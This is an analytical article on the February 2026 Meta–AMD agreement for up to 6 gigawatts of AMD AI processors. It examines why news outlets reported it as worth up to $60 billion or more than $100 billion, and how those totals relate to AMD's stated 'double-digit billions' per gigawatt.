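# What the February 2026 Meta–AMD chip deal is worth: $60 billion, more than $100 billion, or a price per gigawatt

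## The deal and its three price tags

On 24 February 2026 Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), an American chip designer, and Meta Platforms, the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, announced that Meta would install up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's artificial intelligence processors in its data centres. The agreement runs for five years and covers several generations of chips, with the first shipments due in the second half of 2026. Neither company named a total price. Some news organisations valued the deal at up to $60 billion and others at more than $100 billion, while AMD's executives gave only a figure of "double-digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt.

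### What Meta ordered

Most of the hardware is graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many simple calculations at the same time. Nvidia, the market leader, took an early lead in adapting them from video games to AI (Chapman, 2026, *Meta signs AI chips deal that could go up to $100 billion*, Associated Press). GPUs now do most of the calculation in both training an AI model and inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. AMD sells its AI GPUs under the name Instinct.

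The companies sized the order in gigawatts rather than chips. A gigawatt is one billion watts, and Reuters' *AMD clinches second mega chip supply deal, this time with Meta* (2026) put it at roughly the demand of 750,000 homes. A gigawatt of compute is enough AI hardware to draw about that much power, and the full order would draw about as much power as 4.5 million homes. The unit suits a long agreement because a buyer can plan the power supply of its data centres years ahead but cannot easily count chips that AMD has yet to finish designing. However, it makes the price harder to work out, because a gigawatt is not a fixed number of processors. If a later GPU draws more power than its predecessor, fewer of them make up a gigawatt, and each may cost more.

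AMD (2026) announced in its press release that Meta will receive a custom GPU from the MI450 generation for the first gigawatt. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said on an investor call the same morning that engineers started from the tasks Meta runs in the highest volume, then arranged AMD's existing chiplets (small pieces of silicon that share one package) to suit them (transcript in AMD, 2026). Jean Hu, the chief financial officer, added that the custom chip needs no additional tape-out, the step at which a designer sends a finished design to the factory. Meta's GPU is a variant of a product that AMD was going to make anyway, so prices for standard MI450 hardware are at least a rough guide to its price.

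AMD will deliver the GPUs in racks, which are cabinets of computing equipment about the size of a large wardrobe. AMD's Helios rack connects 72 GPUs with central processors and networking so that they work as a single machine. AMD and Meta developed the design jointly through the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware. *AMD Unveils Helios, Its Next-Gen AI Powerhouse* (Mujtaba, 2026) gave a price of $5 million to $5.5 million for a Helios rack with the standard MI455X chip. Meta's racks will hold the custom GPU instead, and neither company has published a price for them.

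Central processors, or CPUs, are the general-purpose chips that coordinate the work and feed data to the GPUs. The first gigawatt of racks uses the sixth generation of AMD's EPYC CPUs, codenamed "Venice". Meta also plans to buy EPYC chips more widely, including a later processor, codenamed "Verano", with features for particular workloads. Reuters counted two generations of CPUs as part of the deal. But the 6 gigawatts refer to Instinct GPUs, so a valuation can be higher if it also includes the CPUs.

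Meta was already a large AMD customer. Su told investors that Meta had deployed millions of EPYC CPUs and "hundreds of megawatts" of two earlier Instinct generations, the MI300 and MI350. A gigawatt is a thousand megawatts, so the first gigawatt of the new order alone is larger than all the Instinct capacity Su described. By late October 2026, Meta had installed the first Helios systems and was testing them, and AMD expected a broader deployment "in the near future" (Dina, 2026, *AMD to invest $1bn in Meta as its Helios racks start running*).

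AMD also gave Meta a warrant, which is unusual in a purchase of computer equipment. A warrant is a right to buy shares at a fixed price, and this one covers up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. Meta would pay $1.6 million in total for about a tenth of the company. It earns the shares in stages, as its GPU purchases grow and AMD's share price rises. The shares' eventual value reduces the real cost of the hardware to Meta, but none of the three published figures includes that reduction.

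### Official documents without a total

AMD's press release contains a quantity, a starting date and a number of shares, but no purchase price. Its only guidance on money is Hu's remark that AMD expects "substantial multi-year revenue growth" from the partnership. Meta's own announcement (2026) repeats the 6 gigawatts and also has no dollar figure. The words "up to" appear before the 6 gigawatts in both texts, but not in AMD's headline.

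AMD's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) appeared the same day. American listed companies must file this form with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, when they enter into a material agreement, and it is usually more precise than a press release. The filing gives the warrant's exercise price, its expiry date of 23 February 2031 and the highest share price that AMD must reach, $600. It also records that Meta made a binding commitment to the first gigawatt, but it gives no price for that gigawatt or for the other five.

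According to the filing, AMD and Meta amended in February a Master Purchase Agreement that they had signed on 23 May 2023. The price terms are probably in the amended agreement, but AMD did not attach the amendment to the filing. The exhibits are the warrant, with some passages redacted as confidential, an agreement on registering the shares for sale, and the press release. An outsider can therefore read most of the terms on which Meta may receive AMD's shares, but not the terms on which it pays for AMD's chips.

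Su told journalists and analysts that the deal would bring in "double-digit billions" of dollars per gigawatt but declined to be more specific, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Spend Billions of Dollars on AMD Gear, Buy Stock* (2026). Chip companies seldom publish what a large customer pays, since the next customer would use the number in its own negotiations. AMD had particular reason to be careful because it was selling the same generation of GPUs to several other buyers.

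### The three figures

Reuters reported the $60 billion total and attributed it to AMD. The Associated Press and the Wall Street Journal reported more than $100 billion, and the trade publication Gulf Industry and the technology site Tom's Hardware repeated the Journal's valuation. The price per gigawatt comes from AMD's investor call, where Hu and Su each gave a version of it.

| Figure | Who published it | Wording | Unit |
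|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $60 billion | Reuters | "up to $60 billion worth" | Dollars for the whole deal, over five years |
| Double-digit billions | AMD, on its investor call | Hu: "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt"; Su: "something like double digit billions per gigawatt" | Dollars of AMD revenue per gigawatt |
| More than $100 billion | Chapman, for the Associated Press | "could potentially be worth more than $100 billion" | Dollars for the whole deal, no period given |
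| More than $100 billion | The Wall Street Journal, as relayed by Gulf Industry | "valued at more than $100 billion" | Dollars for the whole deal, no period given |

The two totals in the table do not overlap, because "up to $60 billion" is a ceiling and "more than $100 billion" is a floor. *Fortune* ran the Associated Press story under a headline saying the deal "could go up to $100 billion", which turns the floor into a ceiling. Taken literally, AMD's phrase covers any amount from $10 billion to just under $100 billion per gigawatt. Both totals fit within that range, since dividing them by the deal's six gigawatts gives $10 billion and about $17 billion.

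The figures also leave open whose money they count. Three quantities are easy to confuse in a deal of this type.

The first is AMD's revenue, meaning what it expects Meta to pay for hardware. Hu's figure is explicitly this kind, since she was telling investors how much "data center AI revenue" to expect. The Reuters total also belongs here, because it describes what AMD agreed to sell. The words used for the $100 billion figure, "worth" and "valued at", are looser and could cover more than AMD's revenue.

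A binding commitment covers only the part of the order that Meta must buy under its contract. AMD can tell investors that it expects revenue from all 6 gigawatts while Meta remains free to buy much less. Both press totals are for the full order, and Meta has not promised to pay either amount.

The full cost of a data centre covers much more than either. Besides the computing hardware, the owner of a one-gigawatt site has to pay for the building, electrical equipment and cooling. Most of that money goes to builders and equipment makers, not to AMD. Estimates of what "a gigawatt" costs often refer to the complete site, so a reader who compares one with AMD's revenue per gigawatt will wrongly conclude that AMD is selling cheaply.

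### Why the deal drew attention

The order is very large for AMD on any of the published figures. AMD (2026) reported record revenue of $34.6 billion for 2025, including $16.6 billion from its data-centre segment, which covers both EPYC CPUs and Instinct GPUs. The lower press total is about 1.7 times the company's 2025 revenue, and the higher one is about 2.9 times. Spread evenly over five years, $60 billion would add $12 billion a year, about a third of AMD's 2025 revenue. A total of $100 billion would add $20 billion a year, more than the data-centre segment's revenue in 2025. Actual deliveries will not be even, but the comparison shows why an investor would care which total is closer to the truth.

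AMD has grown quickly since, so the order is now somewhat smaller relative to its revenue. Revenue was $10.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (AMD, 2026), $11.5 billion in the second (AMD, 2026) and $13.4 billion in the third, up 45% from a year earlier (Blackwood, 2026). The nine-month total of $35.2 billion is already more than AMD's revenue for all of 2025. Little of the growth can have come from the new order, because Meta was still testing its first Helios racks in late October. At the third-quarter pace of about $54 billion a year, $12 billion would be a little over a fifth of revenue and $20 billion a little over a third.

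On 17 February, one week before the AMD announcement, Meta agreed to deploy "millions" of Nvidia processors over the next few years, as Bloomberg's *Meta Deepens Nvidia Ties With Pact for ‘Millions’ of Chips* (2026) reported. Meta already accounted for about 9% of Nvidia's revenue. Meta (2026) gave no price for that purchase either. Meta presented the two orders as part of a policy of buying from several suppliers while it develops its own chips. Santosh Janardhan, its head of infrastructure, told reporters that building at Meta's scale requires more than one chip vendor. For AMD, the order meant that one of Nvidia's largest customers was prepared to run a substantial part of its AI on a competitor's hardware.

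The Meta deal was AMD's second of this kind. In October 2025, AMD announced a deal with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, that was also for 6 gigawatts and included a warrant for about a tenth of AMD's shares. Su told investors that the two orders do not overlap, so together they total up to 12 gigawatts.

AMD's shares rose more than 6% in early trading that day and Nvidia's slipped by about 1%, Reuters reported. Matt Britzman of the investment firm Hargreaves Lansdown called the deal a vote of confidence in AMD's next generation of hardware, but thought that giving up a 10% stake suggested the company "could be struggling to generate organic demand". Dan Coatsworth of AJ Bell, another investment firm, worried about circular transactions, in which chip companies and their customers own pieces of one another and a customer may buy partly because of the shares that come with the sale. On 27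 October 2026 AMD said it would also buy into Meta, putting $1 billion into a share offering that Meta was holding to pay for its AI spending.

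## What AMD said: "double-digit billions" per gigawatt

AMD described the value of the Meta deal twice during its investor call of 24 February 2026, in slightly different words. First, in her prepared remarks, Jean Hu forecast "significant double digit billions of dollars per gigawatt".

Lisa Su gave her version later, in reply to Blayne Curtis of the investment bank Jefferies. Curtis recalled that AMD had "previously talked about a range of dollars per gigawatt", with OpenAI perhaps at the lower end, and asked whether Meta's deal had the same economics. Su answered that revenue from "let's call it the GPUs" would be "something like double digit billions per gigawatt", and that this was the range. She did not say where either customer falls within it. Joshua Buchalter of TD Cowen, another investment bank, had already asked how the two deals compare in timing and value, but Su did not address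 value in her reply.

### Which hardware the revenue covers

Hu's category, "data center AI revenue", has a fairly settled meaning at AMD. On its first-quarter earnings call, AMD (2026) reported server CPUs and data-centre AI as separate businesses within the data-centre segment. That separation and Su's mention of GPUs suggest that the figure excludes the EPYC processors Meta buys for its ordinary servers. AMD could reasonably count the CPUs inside the Helios racks in either business, so it is less clear whether the figure includes them. Su's "let's call it" is not much of a clue, because she says it constantly.

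The figure probably excludes most of the hardware around the chips in a rack. In AMD's *Barclays Annual Global Technology Conference* (2025), a transcript from eleven weeks before the Meta deal, Hu said that AMD does not sell Helios racks, only GPUs, CPUs and "sometimes" scale-up networking, the links that join the GPUs in a rack into one machine. Matt Ramsay, AMD's head of investor relations, added that manufacturing partners sell the servers and racks. AMD licenses the design to them, helps arrange the supply of cables, connectors and power supplies, and takes responsibility for getting working systems to the customer, but the money for those other parts does not pass through its accounts.

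If the Meta deal follows that model, Meta will pay more for a gigawatt of racks than AMD will book as revenue. Bloomberg reported that Meta would buy both chips and computers from AMD, and presented "double-digit billions" as what Meta would spend. AMD's executives were forecasting AMD's revenue, which covers less. At the Barclays event, Hu cited the same distinction as a reason AMD's estimate of its market, just over $1 trillion, is so much smaller than Nvidia's. Prices per gigawatt from different chip companies may therefore cover different parts.

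Whether the per-gigawatt figure includes CPUs will matter more in the later years of the deal. Su told analysts on the first-quarter call that CPUs will take up a growing share of each gigawatt. In the past, one CPU typically served four or eight GPUs. She sees the ratio moving closer to one to one, because AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) create a lot of ordinary computing work. If more of a site's power goes to CPUs, less remains for GPUs, so GPU revenue per gigawatt of total power could fall even as AMD's revenue from the whole site rises.

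### From $10 billion to $99 billion

Taken literally, AMD's "double-digit billions" per gigawatt means $10 billion to $99 billion, or $60 billion to $594 billion for six gigawatts. Only the lower end is of much use. If Meta takes the full order and each gigawatt brings in at least $10 billion, AMD's revenue would be at least $60 billion, which is the most that Reuters said the deal could be worth.

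Other guidance from AMD makes the top half of the range implausible. Su said on the first-quarter call that she expected "tens of billions of dollars" of data-centre AI revenue in 2027 from all customers together. AMD should deliver much of the first gigawatt for Meta and much of the first for OpenAI that year. At $99 billion each, those two gigawatts would bring in $198 billion. If AMD completes both by the end of 2027, and if "tens of billions" means less than $100 billion, the average price per gigawatt cannot be far above $50 billion. This inference rests on two loose phrases, and it fails if either delivery runs well into 2028.

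Hu's word "significant" suggests a figure above $10 billion, since it would be odd to apply it to the smallest double-digit number. Su's use of the word on the first-quarter call fits this reading. She said data-centre AI revenue had grown by a "significant double-digit percentage" in a year. The whole data-centre segment had grown by 57% and server CPUs by more than 50%, so AI growth was probably well above 10%.

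However, AMD does not define such words even when analysts press it. On its November 2025 results call, Stacy Rasgon of Bernstein, a research firm, asked whether "strong double digits" meant more than 20% (AMD, 2025). Hu repeated the guidance, Su suggested that the words might refer to a different comparison, and neither gave a number. On the Meta call, Su dropped "significant" and put "something like" in front of the figure, which makes even the $10 billion minimum less firm. It is reasonable to expect well over $10 billion per gigawatt, but AMD has not promised that.

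### Guidance before and after the Meta call

Curtis did not say when AMD had given the earlier range or what its limits were. By then, AMD had described revenue from the OpenAI deal several times, in different units. In the press release that AMD issued with OpenAI in October 2025, Hu expected "tens of billions of dollars in revenue" from the whole partnership. On the call that morning, Su forecast "double-digit billions" of additional AI revenue a year once deliveries had built up, according to her opening remarks as posted by 100truth行大运, a user of the Chinese investor site Xueqiu, in *AMD(AMD) 宣布 AMD 与 OpenAI 建立战略合作伙伴关系会议记录*.

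Su also mentioned "well over $100 billion" over the next few years. That figure included sales to other customers whom she expected the OpenAI deal to attract, according to CRN's *AMD Stock Skyrockets After Announcing ‘Major’ 6-Gigawatt OpenAI GPU Deal*, so dividing it by OpenAI's six gigawatts does not give a price per gigawatt.

By December, AMD was describing revenue per gigawatt. In an interview on 3 December, transcribed in AMD's *UBS's 2025 Global Technology and AI Conference* (2025), Su said that each gigawatt deployed for OpenAI meant "double-digit billion of revenue". Curtis may have been thinking of this phrase, and Su treated it as the range in her reply. But the recollection that OpenAI was near the lower end suggests a narrower range, perhaps from the questions on the October call or from AMD's analyst day on 11 November.

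| Occasion | Wording | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI press release, October 2025 (Hu, AMD) | "tens of billions of dollars in revenue" | OpenAI deal, total |
| OpenAI call, October 2025 (Su, 100truth行大运) | "double-digit billions" | OpenAI deal, per year |
| OpenAI call, October 2025 (Su, CRN) | "well over $100 billion" | OpenAI and other customers, over several years |
| UBS conference, December 2025 (Su, AMD) | "double-digit billion of revenue" | OpenAI deal, per gigawatt |
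| Meta call, February 2026 (Hu, AMD) | "significant double digit billions of dollars" | Meta deal, per gigawatt |
| Meta call, February 2026 (Su, AMD) | "something like double digit billions" | Meta deal, GPUs, per gigawatt |
| First-quarter results call, 2026 (Su, AMD) | "tens of billions of dollars" | All AI customers, in 2027 |

Together, two of these statements suggest a price range for OpenAI. If each of its six gigawatts brings in at least $10 billion, the total is at least $60 billion. If the total is also "tens of billions", it is presumably less than $100 billion. OpenAI's price would then be between $10 billion and just under $17 billion per gigawatt, which agrees with Curtis's memory of a customer at the lower end. Cutress (2025), in *AMD and OpenAI*, put the potential sales value of that deal at $90 billion, or $15 billion per gigawatt. But Hu may have been using "tens of billions"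 loosely, or counting only the next few years. The range would apply to Meta only if the two companies pay similar prices, which Su left open.

AMD's guidance after February is no easier to convert into a price per gigawatt. Su's forecast for 2027 is an annual amount, and so is her forecast on AMD's 4 August results call that data-centre sales would double that year (SiliconANGLE, 2026). To convert either one, an outsider would need to know how many gigawatts AMD will ship in 2027 and how much of the revenue will come from CPUs.

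### The case for a unit price

Neither Su nor Hu explained on the Meta call why AMD quoted revenue by the gigawatt, so any account of its motives is inference. But AMD's statements support a good case for quoting it that way.

The best argument for quoting a price per gigawatt is that it stays correct however much Meta buys. A total for all six gigawatts would include five that Meta has not committed to buy. Investors can instead multiply the price by the number of gigawatts they expect Meta to buy.

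Much of the hardware is also unfinished. Su told Mark Lipacis of the investment bank Evercore ISI that AMD was well into developing the MI500, the generation after the MI450, and expected to fit each generation more closely to Meta's work. This suggests that the later chips have no firm price, though AMD did not say so on the call. The contract could contain a pricing formula, but the cost of making the chips would still be uncertain. On the first-quarter call, Su said the memory market was tight and costs were rising, and AI GPUs need a lot of memory. AMD would have had to forecast prices as far ahead as 2031 to publish a total in February 2026.

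The main reason for AMD's vagueness was probably its negotiations with other buyers, though AMD did not cite them. Su said on the Meta call that "a number of other strategic partnerships" were under way. Timothy Arcuri of UBS asked whether the next large customer would want the same kind of deal, and Vivek Arya of Bank of America asked much the same. They were worried about the shares AMD was giving away, but the concern applies equally to price. Five months later, AMD (2026) announced that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, would deploy up to 2 gigawatts of MI450 GPUs.

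Uncertainty about later chips and orders is a good reason not to give a total, but it doesn't justify a tenfold range for the first gigawatt. AMD already had a committed buyer for that gigawatt, a chip in testing and a delivery date within the year. It could have said "between $15 billion and $20 billion", for example, without forecasting anything beyond the MI450. The remaining reason for giving such a wide range is commercial secrecy, which doesn't help readers.

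### What the wide range costs readers

"Double-digit billions" could mean that the first gigawatt brings in $10 billion, equal to 29% of AMD's 2025 revenue, or $40 billion, which is more than AMD's entire 2025 revenue. An investor therefore cannot tell from the phrase whether Meta's committed purchase is a large order or one big enough to more than double AMD's revenue from its 2025 level.

Profit estimates do not establish the price per gigawatt either. Arya told Su on the call that AMD stood to earn about $30 billion to $35 billion in net income from the deal. Su did not dispute the figure, but it was Arya's estimate, not AMD's. Calculating a price from it requires a profit margin, and the choice of margin changes the result by a factor of two. In the first quarter of 2026, AMD's operating profit was 25% of revenue, and it expected to pay tax at 13%. At those rates, and assuming Arya meant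 all six gigawatts, the profit implies revenue of about $23 billion to $27 billion per gigawatt.

That calculation probably overstates the price. Hu said that the custom chip adds very little to AMD's operating costs, so more of the revenue should remain as profit. If AMD keeps 50% of the revenue after the cost of making the chips (slightly below its company-wide average of 55%) and has no other costs except tax, the same profit implies only $11.5 billion to $13.4 billion per gigawatt.

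The phrase is also almost impossible to prove wrong. Hu's forecast will be accurate whether Meta's first gigawatt brings in $12 billion or $35 billion. Su could also use the same phrase for both the Meta and OpenAI deals even if Meta paid $5 billion more per gigawatt, a difference of $30 billion over six gigawatts, which is close to AMD's entire revenue for 2025.

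## How news reports reached $60 billion and more than $100 billion

AMD's phrase gave a rough price per gigawatt but no total. On 24 February, some reporters quoted the phrase without adding a total. Others reported $60 billion or more than $100 billion, although they seem to have heard the same briefing.

### One briefing, different reports

Su and Santosh Janardhan of Meta spoke to reporters that day, and the published quotations suggest which outlets were listening. Reuters quoted Su as saying "Meta is making a big bet on AMD." *Meta agrees multibillion-dollar chip deal with AMD* (2026), a Financial Times story republished by the Irish Times, has "Meta is taking a big bet on AMD" and also quotes Su's hope that AMD would always have "a clear seat at the table" when Meta planned its next purchase. *What AMD's $100 billion deal with Meta means for CEO Lisa Su* (Hinchliffe, 2026) quotes almost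 the same sentence from the Wall Street Journal. Small differences in wording are normal when several people take notes on one conversation.

The Financial Times called the deal "multibillion dollar" and quoted Su's price per gigawatt without calculating a total from it. Bloomberg did the same and added that Su would not be more specific. Reuters put the deal's value at up to $60 billion, and the Journal put it at more than $100 billion.

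If Su had named a total in the briefing, the Financial Times and Bloomberg would very probably have printed it, and Reuters and the Journal would have reported the same figure. So each total probably came from somewhere else, such as a calculation, an analyst or a separate conversation with someone at AMD.

Particle News' *Meta strikes multi year 6 GW AI compute deal with AMD*, a later automated digest, attributes "roughly $100 billion" to both the Financial Times and the Journal. The Financial Times story in the Irish Times does not include that figure, so the digest is not evidence that a second newspaper arrived at it.

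### Reuters and the $60 billion

The earliest version seems to be Reuters' two-sentence story *AMD secures Meta as next big AI chip customer* (2026). According to its first sentence, AMD "said on Tuesday" that it had agreed to sell Meta up to $60 billion worth of AI chips over five years. Max Cherney and Stephen Nellis then wrote a full story, in which the only market news was AMD's Monday closing price of $196.60. Reuters updated that story at least three times. One update has AMD's shares up more than 11% before the market opened, the next has them up more than 6% in early trading, and the last adds comments from two investment firms. The $60 billion sentence is the same in every version, and none has a correction.

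There is good reason to believe Reuters's attribution of the $60 billion figure to AMD. The same story marks Reuters's own estimate, that four technology companies would spend at least $630 billion in 2026, with "according to Reuters calculations", but it doesn't mark the $60 billion that way. Other sources support the remaining details in the sentence, since Bloomberg separately reported a five-year period and AMD's filing confirms the size of the warrant. Cherney and Nellis also had direct access to Su, and AMD had plenty of time to object to the first line while the story went through three rounds of updates.

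However, Reuters did not report where AMD gave the number, which is not in AMD's press release, regulatory filing or investor call. The story quotes Su on Mark Zuckerberg's ambitions, the custom CPU and Meta's bet on AMD, but not on the total, which would have been more newsworthy.

A ceiling of $60 billion also fits badly with what AMD was telling investors. Over six gigawatts, it averages at most $10 billion per gigawatt. That same morning Hu, AMD's finance chief, forecast "significant" double-digit billions per gigawatt, which means at least $10 billion. It would be odd for AMD to tell Reuters that the most the deal could bring in was the least Hu had just forecast, though the figure it gave Reuters could have left out some hardware or assumed cheaper chips later on.

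Other outlets repeated the figure with more confidence than Reuters had shown. On 1 March, Cyprus Mail's *Meta to take potential 10 per cent stake in AMD* (2026) reported that AMD had announced the $60 billion, where Reuters had used the word "said". In May, GMT Eight's *AMD Gains Ground with Strong Q2 by $60 Billion Meta Deal* (2026) omitted "up to" from its headline. Neither article adds evidence of where the number came from.

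Reuters took a different approach in July, when AMD agreed to supply Anthropic with up to 2 gigawatts of MI450 chips. Reuters' *AMD to sell Anthropic tens of billions in AI servers* (2026) put the sale at "tens of billions of dollars" and said, citing AMD executives, that one gigawatt can cost double-digit billions, a phrase the February stories had not included. Reuters set no upper limit this time. Multiplying the largest possible order by the lowest possible price, 2 gigawatts at $10 billion each, would have given "up to $20 billion". The July story neither confirms nor withdraws the February figure, since different reporters wrote it and it does not mention the Meta order or the $60 billion.

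### Six times ten

The simplest explanation for the $60 billion figure is that someone multiplied six gigawatts by $10 billion per gigawatt, the least that "double-digit billions" can mean. This is an inference, since neither Reuters nor AMD has described the calculation, and such a round number could have come from somewhere else. But $60 billion exactly matches the bottom of AMD's range, and "double-digit billions" was the only price guidance AMD gave that day.

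If that is what happened, the multiplication was correct but the words "up to" were wrong. The deal's value is the number of gigawatts Meta buys times the average price per gigawatt. AMD set a maximum of six gigawatts and implied a minimum average price of $10 billion per gigawatt, so multiplying the two gives neither a maximum nor a minimum for the total. At $15 billion per gigawatt, for instance, Meta would pay $90 billion for the full order but only $15 billion if it stopped after the first gigawatt.

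The mistake could easily have come from the wording of Meta's order, which was for "up to 6 gigawatts". A writer who replaces the gigawatts with dollars and leaves the rest of the sentence alone gets "up to $60 billion", but "up to" applies only to the quantity. A correct version would be "at least $60 billion if Meta takes the full order".

Tom's Hardware had already done this calculation more carefully for AMD's earlier deal with OpenAI, which was also for six gigawatts. In October 2025, its *OpenAI and AMD announce multibillion-dollar partnership* reported that AMD had put each gigawatt at "tens of billions of dollars" and concluded that the deal was possibly worth "upwards of $60 billion". That is again six times $10 billion, but Tom's Hardware presented it as a minimum. The article shows that at least one newsroom reasoned this way before the Meta deal, but not that Reuters did.

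$60 billion is the easiest total to defend as a minimum for the full order, because its only price assumption comes from AMD's own guidance. A higher total requires a reason to think a gigawatt would cost more than $10 billion.

### The Wall Street Journal's higher figure

Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Meta strike $100 billion AI deal* attributes to the Journal both a deal value of more than $100 billion and "tens of billions in revenue" for AMD from each gigawatt. The revenue figure is close to what Su said at the briefing. A total above $100 billion requires an average price above about $16.7 billion per gigawatt, so it cannot be calculated from AMD's minimum alone.

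The "more than $100 billion" figure could come from reading "tens of billions" per gigawatt literally. The plural suggests at least two tens, or $20 billion, which would make six gigawatts worth at least $120 billion. "More than $100 billion" would then be true, but an odd way to describe a minimum of $120 billion. The Journal more likely used "tens of billions" loosely to mean "double-digit billions", as Tom's Hardware had done in October. If so, the total doesn't follow from the price per gigawatt, and the Journal must have had another source or made a further assumption.

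The Journal could plausibly have had another source for its figure, given its record on AMD. Su had spoken to the paper about the OpenAI deal in October 2025, and Reuters credited it with first reporting AMD's agreement with Anthropic in July 2026, including talks about AMD guaranteeing Anthropic's data-centre leases. Reporters with that access might well have learned roughly what Meta expected to pay. But none of the articles that repeat the Journal's figure mentions an executive, a document or an analyst as its source.

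Meta could afford either total, so its budget does not help to choose between them. The Financial Times reported that Meta planned to spend as much as $135 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. Spread evenly over five years, $100 billion would take about 15% of that amount each year, and $60 billion about 9%. Both shares are plausible for a company that also buys chips from Nvidia and designs its own.

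### How the $100 billion spread

By the end of the day, "more than $100 billion" had appeared in many more places than $60 billion. Most of the outlets that named a source for it cited the Journal, so the number of reports overstates the support for the figure. SiliconANGLE (2026) and Built In's *Meta and AMD Announce New AI Infrastructure Deal Worth Billions* (2026) both cited the Journal. City AM's *Meta strikes AMD chip deal as AI spend continues to boom* gave the same value without attribution, and Neowin's *AMD lands massive 100+ billion GPU deal with Meta* credited analysts.

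| Outlet or author | Wording in the article | Source given for the value |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | "worth more than $100 billion" | Wall Street Journal |
| SiliconANGLE | "could top $100 billion" | Wall Street Journal |
| Built In | "worth more than $100 billion" | Wall Street Journal |
| Hinchliffe, for *Fortune* | "valued at more than $100 billion" | None |
| City AM | "valued at more than $100bn" | None |
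| Chapman, for the Associated Press | "could potentially be worth more than $100 billion" | None |
| Neowin | "over $100 billion" | Analysts |

In her next paragraph, Hinchliffe cited the Journal for Su's remarks, so she probably took the value from there too. The source of the Associated Press's figure is less clear. Chapman's "could potentially be worth" is close to SiliconANGLE's version of the Journal's report, but she could also have spoken to an analyst or done her own calculation. The table may contain only one independent estimate, or two if the analysts Neowin mentioned worked separately from the Journal.

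Saying the deal "could top" a figure is more accurate than saying it "is worth" that much, because the second wording implies that Meta will buy the full 6 gigawatts when it has committed to only the first.

Headline writers were less careful. *Fortune*'s headline used "could go up to $100 billion", and San Mateo Daily Journal's *Facebook owner Meta to buy AI chips from AMD* ran the Associated Press story with "worth up to $100 billion" in its headline. Two publications are unlikely to have made the same change separately, so the "up to" probably came from the Associated Press. Where headline and article conflict, the article is the better guide, since its wording agrees with the Journal's and a headline has to be short.

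Other headlines dropped the qualifier. Tom's Hardware and Hinchliffe both called it a "$100 billion" deal in their headlines, though their articles put it above that amount. *Fortune* used the same figure in the headline of an Associated Press market report that day. Someone who read only the headlines would think the price was exactly $100 billion, which no reporter had claimed.

Wallstreetcn's *AMD secures a $100 billion order from Meta* (2026) was unusual in citing both Reuters and the Journal. It combined their figures into a value "between $60 billion and over $100 billion", which turned Reuters' maximum of $60 billion into a minimum. The number may be better used as a minimum, though Wallstreetcn used it that way by accident. The article also opens by describing the deal as worth "up to hundreds of billions of dollars", which neither source supports and which may be a translation error.

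### Wolfe Research's price per gigawatt

According to Neowin, analysts at Wolfe Research, an investment research firm, valued the deal at $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt, or $90 billion to $120 billion for all six. This is the most useful support for the higher total because, unlike the Journal's total, it includes a price per gigawatt, so a reader can adjust it if Meta buys less. The table below makes this adjustment for Wolfe's range and for AMD's minimum, assuming each gigawatt costs the same.

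| AMD revenue per gigawatt | 1 gigawatt | 3 gigawatts | 5 gigawatts | 6 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion (AMD's minimum) | $10 billion | $30 billion | $50 billion | $60 billion |
| $15 billion (Wolfe, low) | $15 billion | $45 billion | $75 billion | $90 billion |
| $17.5 billion (Wolfe, middle) | $17.5 billion | $52.5 billion | $87.5 billion | $105 billion |
| $20 billion (Wolfe, high) | $20 billion | $60 billion | $100 billion | $120 billion |

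"More than $100 billion" is correct only in the bottom two rows, and only if Meta takes more than five gigawatts. At Wolfe's lowest price, the full order comes to $90 billion, so Neowin's "over $100 billion" fits most of Wolfe's range but not all of it. Reuters' ceiling of $60 billion is a third below that lowest estimate. It would be correct only if Meta stopped early, for example after three gigawatts at $20 billion each.

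Wolfe's range is also moderate compared with the prices implied by the profit estimate that Vivek Arya of Bank of America put to Su. Depending on the margin, Arya's estimate implied either about $11.5 billion to $13.4 billion per gigawatt or about $23 billion to $27 billion, and Wolfe's range lies between the two. At the lower range, the full order would be worth $69 billion to $80 billion, which is above Reuters' maximum and below the Journal's minimum. The true total could easily be between those two limits, in which case neither headline would be right.

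The Wolfe estimate warrants caution because Neowin did not explain how the analysts reached it or which hardware they included, and the article lists only Meta and AMD as its sources. The article also wrongly describes the 6 gigawatts as computing capacity "rather than electricity draw", which suggests that the writer was not very familiar with the subject. An estimate based on the number and price of the chips would be a better test.

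Unlike most coverage, Neowin noted that Meta was already buying from AMD, so not all of the $90 billion to $120 billion is new business. Some of it may replace orders Meta would have placed anyway. An investor who adds the full amount to an existing AMD revenue forecast would count those orders twice.

Reuters and the Journal more likely disagreed about the price of the same hardware than counted different things. Both totals could be right if Meta paid AMD $60 billion for chips and other companies more than $40 billion for the rest of the racks. Reuters wrote of "artificial intelligence chips", whereas Bloomberg and Wallstreetcn described a purchase of chips and other equipment. But Tom's Hardware reported that the Journal's price per gigawatt was revenue for AMD, which excludes money paid to other suppliers. The Journal could have used one definition for the price and another for the total,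 but nothing in the coverage suggests that it did.

### Other places the $100 billion could have come from

In the comments on Tom's Hardware, one reader asked whether $100 billion was "a good luck number or something". Another replied that 160 million AMD shares at $600, the highest price target in the warrant, would be worth $96 billion. That is slightly less than "more than $100 billion", and it is the value of what AMD might give Meta, not what Meta would pay AMD. The calculation is a reader's guess, and no news report made the same one.

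A mix-up with the OpenAI deal is more plausible. CRN reported that Su said in October 2025 that the OpenAI partnership could bring in "well over $100 billion" within a few years. The OpenAI and Meta deals are easy to confuse because they match in gigawatts, start date and number of shares. A reporter in February could have found Su's number and assumed that the Meta deal, being the same size, had the same value.

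However, Su's October figure also covered the other customers she expected to follow OpenAI. Meta was already buying from AMD, so its order may be part of that $100 billion. Even at AMD's minimum of $10 billion per gigawatt, the OpenAI and Meta orders together would bring in $120 billion if both customers bought the full amount. Using Su's figure as the value of the Meta deal would count OpenAI's purchases as Meta's.

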